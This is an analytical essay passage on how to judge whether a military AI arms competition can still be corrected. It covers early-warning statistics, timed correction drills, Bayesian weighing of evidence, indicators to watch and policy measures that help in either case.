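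The closest test on an arms competition was less successful. In *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network*, Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay (2022) built a model in which friendly and hostile ties between states influence each other until peace abruptly gives way to general war. In the model, the rate at which states recover from shocks is roughly proportional to the square root of their distance from the threshold, so at a quarter of the distance they recover half as fast. They then looked for this pattern among the five great powers in the four decades before 1914, treating alliances and lasting rivalries as the normal state and military disputes as the shocks. Recovery rates varied widely and did not fall consistently as the war approached. They suggest that data on all the European states would provide a better test.

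Results from other fields are also discouraging. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, followed ten honeybee colonies, five of which collapsed after mites infested them. They measured how often each warning sign ranked a collapsing colony as more endangered than a surviving one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. With daily data, rising variance scored 32 percent and rising autocorrelation 48 percent. In simulations, even frequent measurements took more than four years to produce a lasting signal. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached a similarly sceptical conclusion about lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

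False alarms are part of the problem. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs although they have no threshold to cross. One reason, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), is that variance and autocorrelation can both rise just because shocks become more persistent. For example, a long war in Europe could make relations between Washington and Beijing more volatile without bringing them any closer to a point of no return.

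The method also misses some real transitions. It detects systems that drift slowly towards a threshold, but *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) explains that a system that crosses one purely by chance gives no warning. A transition caused by a sudden shock, such as a war over Taiwan, might not give one either. *Early warning signals* (2013) therefore advises researchers to establish first whether a system belongs to a class that produces these signals, which nobody has done for military AI.

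The main difficulty is that arms competitions supply too little data. If the true value of φ is 0.5, an analyst with 800 observations can usually place it between about 0.44 and 0.56. With 20 observations, or five years of quarterly figures, the range is about 0.12 to 0.88, too wide to tell a quick recovery from a slow one. The two years that Russia needed to develop the V2U drone's guidance would yield only eight quarterly figures. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating the rates of missed warnings and false alarms before relying on any signal. Estimating those rates for an arms competition would require many past competitions with known outcomes.

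Wars are different because they happen often enough to supply data. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) found that a war between states is more likely to start within three months when conflict-related news about a country increases and becomes more erratic. Such forecasts could help diplomats prepare for a crisis, but they don't show whether states could repair the damage afterwards or change what they build.

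### Timing the correction loop

For the bees, the simplest measure, a fall in average temperature, scored 57 to 66 percent, better than any of the more sophisticated signs. The equivalent for military AI is to measure correction directly, by making something go wrong on purpose and timing the response.

An air force could plant a known fault in a training copy of its targeting software and record how long crews take to notice. It could then give investigators the records of several staged strikes and see whether they can tell which ones the fault affected. A staff exercise would show how long it takes to obtain an order to stop. Finally, the air force could recall the software and measure how long it takes every unit to remove it.

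The spread of the results matters as much as the average. If correction takes 10 minutes in half of the drills and 50 in the other half, the average is 30. If the damage becomes irreversible after 40 minutes, correction would come too late half the time, even though the average is 10 minutes below the limit.

Timing each step also has the advantage that analysts can at least agree on the units, such as minutes or days. Sienicki and Sienicki instead define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, and they point out that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

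A force that fails its peacetime drills has a serious problem, but drills probably give too favourable a picture, because a force can pass them and still fail in war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that war would make AI failures harder to observe, attribute and stop, though it calls this the most speculative part of its argument.

Drills also measure states' ability but not their willingness, which has to be tested with a real concession. For example, two rivals might each suspend autonomous patrols in one strait for six months and let the other confirm it. Doing so would show little about whether they would give up a weapon they depended on, but refusing even this small concession would suggest that they would refuse larger ones too. Actually giving up such a weapon would be stronger evidence of willingness, though refusing to do so would reveal little about whether they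 would accept smaller limits.

### Weighing the evidence

One would expect weak treaties in an uncorrectable arms competition, but they're also common in competitions that states can still correct, so weak treaties alone don't show that a competition is uncorrectable. Overlooking this is an easy mistake, and the prosecution made the same one in a California criminal case. As Boettiger and Hastings recount, a mathematics instructor testified that the chance of a random person matching the culprit's description was less than 1 in 12 million. The prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent, although several people in a large city might fit the description. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968 because it rested on this calculation.

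Bayes' rule avoids the mistake by asking how likely the evidence is in each case. It works with odds, so a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 0.25, or 20 to 80. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if crossed ÷ chance if not crossed)

The table below starts from a 20 percent probability that the threshold has been crossed. "Not crossed" covers both correctable and strained regimes. All the numbers are illustrative. The first three pieces of evidence are real, but the fourth is an event that has not been publicly confirmed.

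| Evidence | Chance if crossed | Chance if not crossed | Ratio | Probability of "crossed" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 20% |
| States agree only a weak mandate for treaty talks | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Military AI spreads rapidly on the battlefield | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 34% |
| Nuclear states keep their promises of human control | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 20% |
| A state withdraws a useful fielded system after it does harm | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 2.5% |

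The first three developments fill most news coverage of the subject, but together they barely change the probability that the competition has become uncorrectable. Two of them are likely whether or not the threshold has been crossed, and the third roughly cancels them out. The withdrawal lowers that probability because it would be rare in an uncorrectable competition and fairly common in a correctable one. An event is useful evidence when it is much more likely in one regime than in the other, regardless of how dramatic it is.

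The nuclear promises may be weaker evidence than their ratio implies, since governments may have wanted to keep people in charge anyway. If the chances were 0.75 and 0.80 instead of 0.40 and 0.80, the probability after three pieces of evidence would be 32 percent.

The absence of a confirmed withdrawal is also evidence that the competition has become uncorrectable, but secrecy weakens it. If outsiders would notice every withdrawal, the chance of seeing none would be 95 percent if the competition were uncorrectable and 50 percent if it were not, so seeing none would raise the probability that it is uncorrectable from 20 to 32 percent. If outsiders would notice only one withdrawal in five, those chances would be 99 and 90 percent, and the probability would rise only to 22 percent. Secrecy would not weaken the evidence from a withdrawal that was confirmed, so one such case could outweigh years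 in which nobody reported any.

The US decision to take the Patriot offline in 2003 would be weak evidence that military competition can still be corrected, because the war was going so well that the US gave up little by doing so. Stronger evidence would be a state giving up a system it still needs while a competitor keeps a similar one. Even then, the withdrawal of targeting software would be little evidence about small drones, because different uses of military AI may be in different regimes.

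Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent within each regime. The weak treaty mandate and the spread of AI on the battlefield are not independent, because the war in Ukraine and the hostility around it contributed to both. Suppose that when military AI is already spreading fast, the chance of a weak mandate is 92 percent if the threshold has been crossed and 75 percent if it has not. The mandate's ratio is then about 1.2 instead of 1.5, and the two developments together raise the probability that the threshold has been crossed to 29 percent instead of 34.

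The error grows with the length of the list. Ten independent setbacks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 20 to 94 percent. If all ten followed automatically from one cause, they would count as a single setback and raise it only to 27 percent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* warns about this error in its own analysis, because the spread of AI drives several of the dangers the paper describes and could be counted more than once.

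People also start from very different estimates. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, examined a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records debated long-run dangers, often for dozens of hours. Clancy estimates that the experts' final forecasts for engineered diseases implied an annual extinction risk 140 times that implied by the other group's. Suppose one person starts with a 5 percent probability that the threshold has been crossed and another starts with 60 percent. With the ratios in the table, the first three pieces of evidence would leave both almost exactly where they began, and the withdrawal would then bring them to about 0.5 and 13 percent. They would still disagree, but both would think a crossing unlikely.

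### Indicators to watch

The best indicators involve a real sacrifice or a measurable length of time. This table lists what each result would suggest, but no result is decisive alone.

| Indicator | Evidence that correction works | Evidence that it does not | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to confirmed harm | A state withdraws a system it needs while a rival keeps one | It goes on using the system unchanged | Budgets, inquiries, wreckage from later attacks |
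| Tracing failures | Investigators establish within months whether software was to blame | Officials repeatedly cannot tell | Accident reports, court cases, legislative hearings |
| Checks on proposed targets | Reviewers get more time after errors | Reviewers get less time as lists grow | Audits, testimony from serving and former staff |
| Speed of rules | A limit takes effect while the weapons it covers are still in use | Forces replace the weapons first | Treaty records compared with recovered weapons |
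| AI incident channel | Rivals exchange logs during a real incident | One side does not answer | Official statements, later memoirs and archives |
| Nuclear launch decisions | A state that doubts it could retaliate keeps people in charge | It automates the launch | Doctrine, exercises, intelligence disclosures |
| Supply of parts | A cut-off lasts and reduces attacks | Makers find substitutes within weeks | Customs data, components in wreckage |
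| Recovery from crises | Military talks resume sooner after each clash | Each break lasts longer | Diplomatic calendars |

The first row separates the regimes best but will rarely give a result, because it requires a confirmed harm, a known cause and a system that the state would not want to lose. The last row is easy to track but is weak evidence, since diplomats can resume talks that change nothing. Like the statistical warning signs, it also has too little data.

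A strained regime would produce mixed or late results. For example, investigators might trace a faulty strike to its software, but only after the same software had chosen thousands of other targets over five years.

Governments may try to look good on any indicator that outsiders watch, for example by retiring an obsolete drone and presenting this as restraint. Observers can guard against this by deciding in advance what counts. They might count a retirement only if the armed forces had used the system in combat in the previous six months. They should also set a date by which they expect a result. Without a fixed criterion and a deadline, someone who believes that correction works can always wait for the next opportunity, and someone who believes it doesn't can dismiss every success as too small.

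### The cost of each mistake

If governments wrongly conclude that the threshold has been crossed, they despair and abandon remedies that still work. Charles Ferguson urges the West to arm faster partly because he doubts that anyone can control AI weapons. If he is wrong, following his advice could help produce the situation he describes.

How sure would a government have to be before giving up made sense? Let p be the probability that the threshold has been crossed, L the harm that remedies would prevent if it has not been, and c the cost of keeping them going. They are worth paying for as long as

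(1 − p)L > c

If the remedies cost 5 percent of the harm they could prevent, a government should keep paying for them until it is more than 95 percent sure that they are useless. Talks, inspectors and hotlines are cheap compared with a major war, so concluding that the competition is probably uncorrectable is not a good reason to stop funding them. The case is weaker for remedies that require a state to give up a useful weapon, because doing so adds the risk of losing a war.

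The opposite mistake is to assume that plenty of time remains. If the competition is still correctable but has a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold each year, a government that waits four years for better evidence has a 19 percent chance of getting it too late. Missing the last chance to correct the competition can't be undone, whereas governments that despaired and walked out of talks can sometimes return to them.

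Leaders may be especially prone to false confidence. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) describes biases that can influence leaders more freely in many new nuclear powers, because institutions and public opinion constrain those leaders less. One is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, which would make leaders think they can correct an error sooner than they can. Another is the illusion of validity, excessive trust in one's own judgements. According to Chatham House, overconfident policymakers also tend to underestimate the consequences of not pursuing arms control.

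### What makes sense in either regime

Governments can act before they know which regime they are in, because some measures help whether or not the competition can still be corrected. Recorders that log what a weapon's software detected and why it fired would help investigators enforce a rule if states can still agree on one, and would help an army find out why its drones hit its own troops even if states can't agree. Giving nuclear commanders more time to check a warning would help prevent a disastrous accident while the competition is still correctable, and it would be even more valuable if nothing else could stop one.

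The same reasoning supports maintaining alternatives. Croy advised making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct, in place of Collingridge's general preference for such technologies. An army could follow Croy's advice by keeping enough analysts to find targets without software. It could then withdraw a faulty program, or keep finding targets if an enemy disabled the program.

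Delay can also be valuable in either regime. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that governments could keep secret military research apart from open science for more than about five years. Clancy replies that a few years could matter a great deal if AI is about to transform the world. Defenders could use that time to repair software, even if the dangerous capability eventually spread.

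*Strategic competition in the age of AI*, RAND Europe's toolkit for the British government by Black, Eken and colleagues, recommends several measures of this kind, including openness and confidence-building with competitors such as China, small-group agreements on urgent nuclear and biological risks, and research into AI for verification. It also recommends that Britain speed up its own military use of AI and slow down its adversaries'. The value of those steps depends much more on the regime, because they may make restraint harder to agree on if it is still possible, but falling behind is the greater danger if it isn't.

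Sabotaging a rival's data centres or unilaterally giving up a valuable weapon also relies on a guess about which regime society is in. Sabotage risks starting a war that an agreement might have avoided, and giving up a weapon helps only if others do the same.

Measures that are useful in either regime are easy to agree on because they require little of anyone, so a government could fill its programme with them while the time for a real limit runs out. It therefore also has to fund some measures that are useful only if correction is still possible, such as negotiators with authority to trade away a weapon and inspectors trained before a treaty exists.
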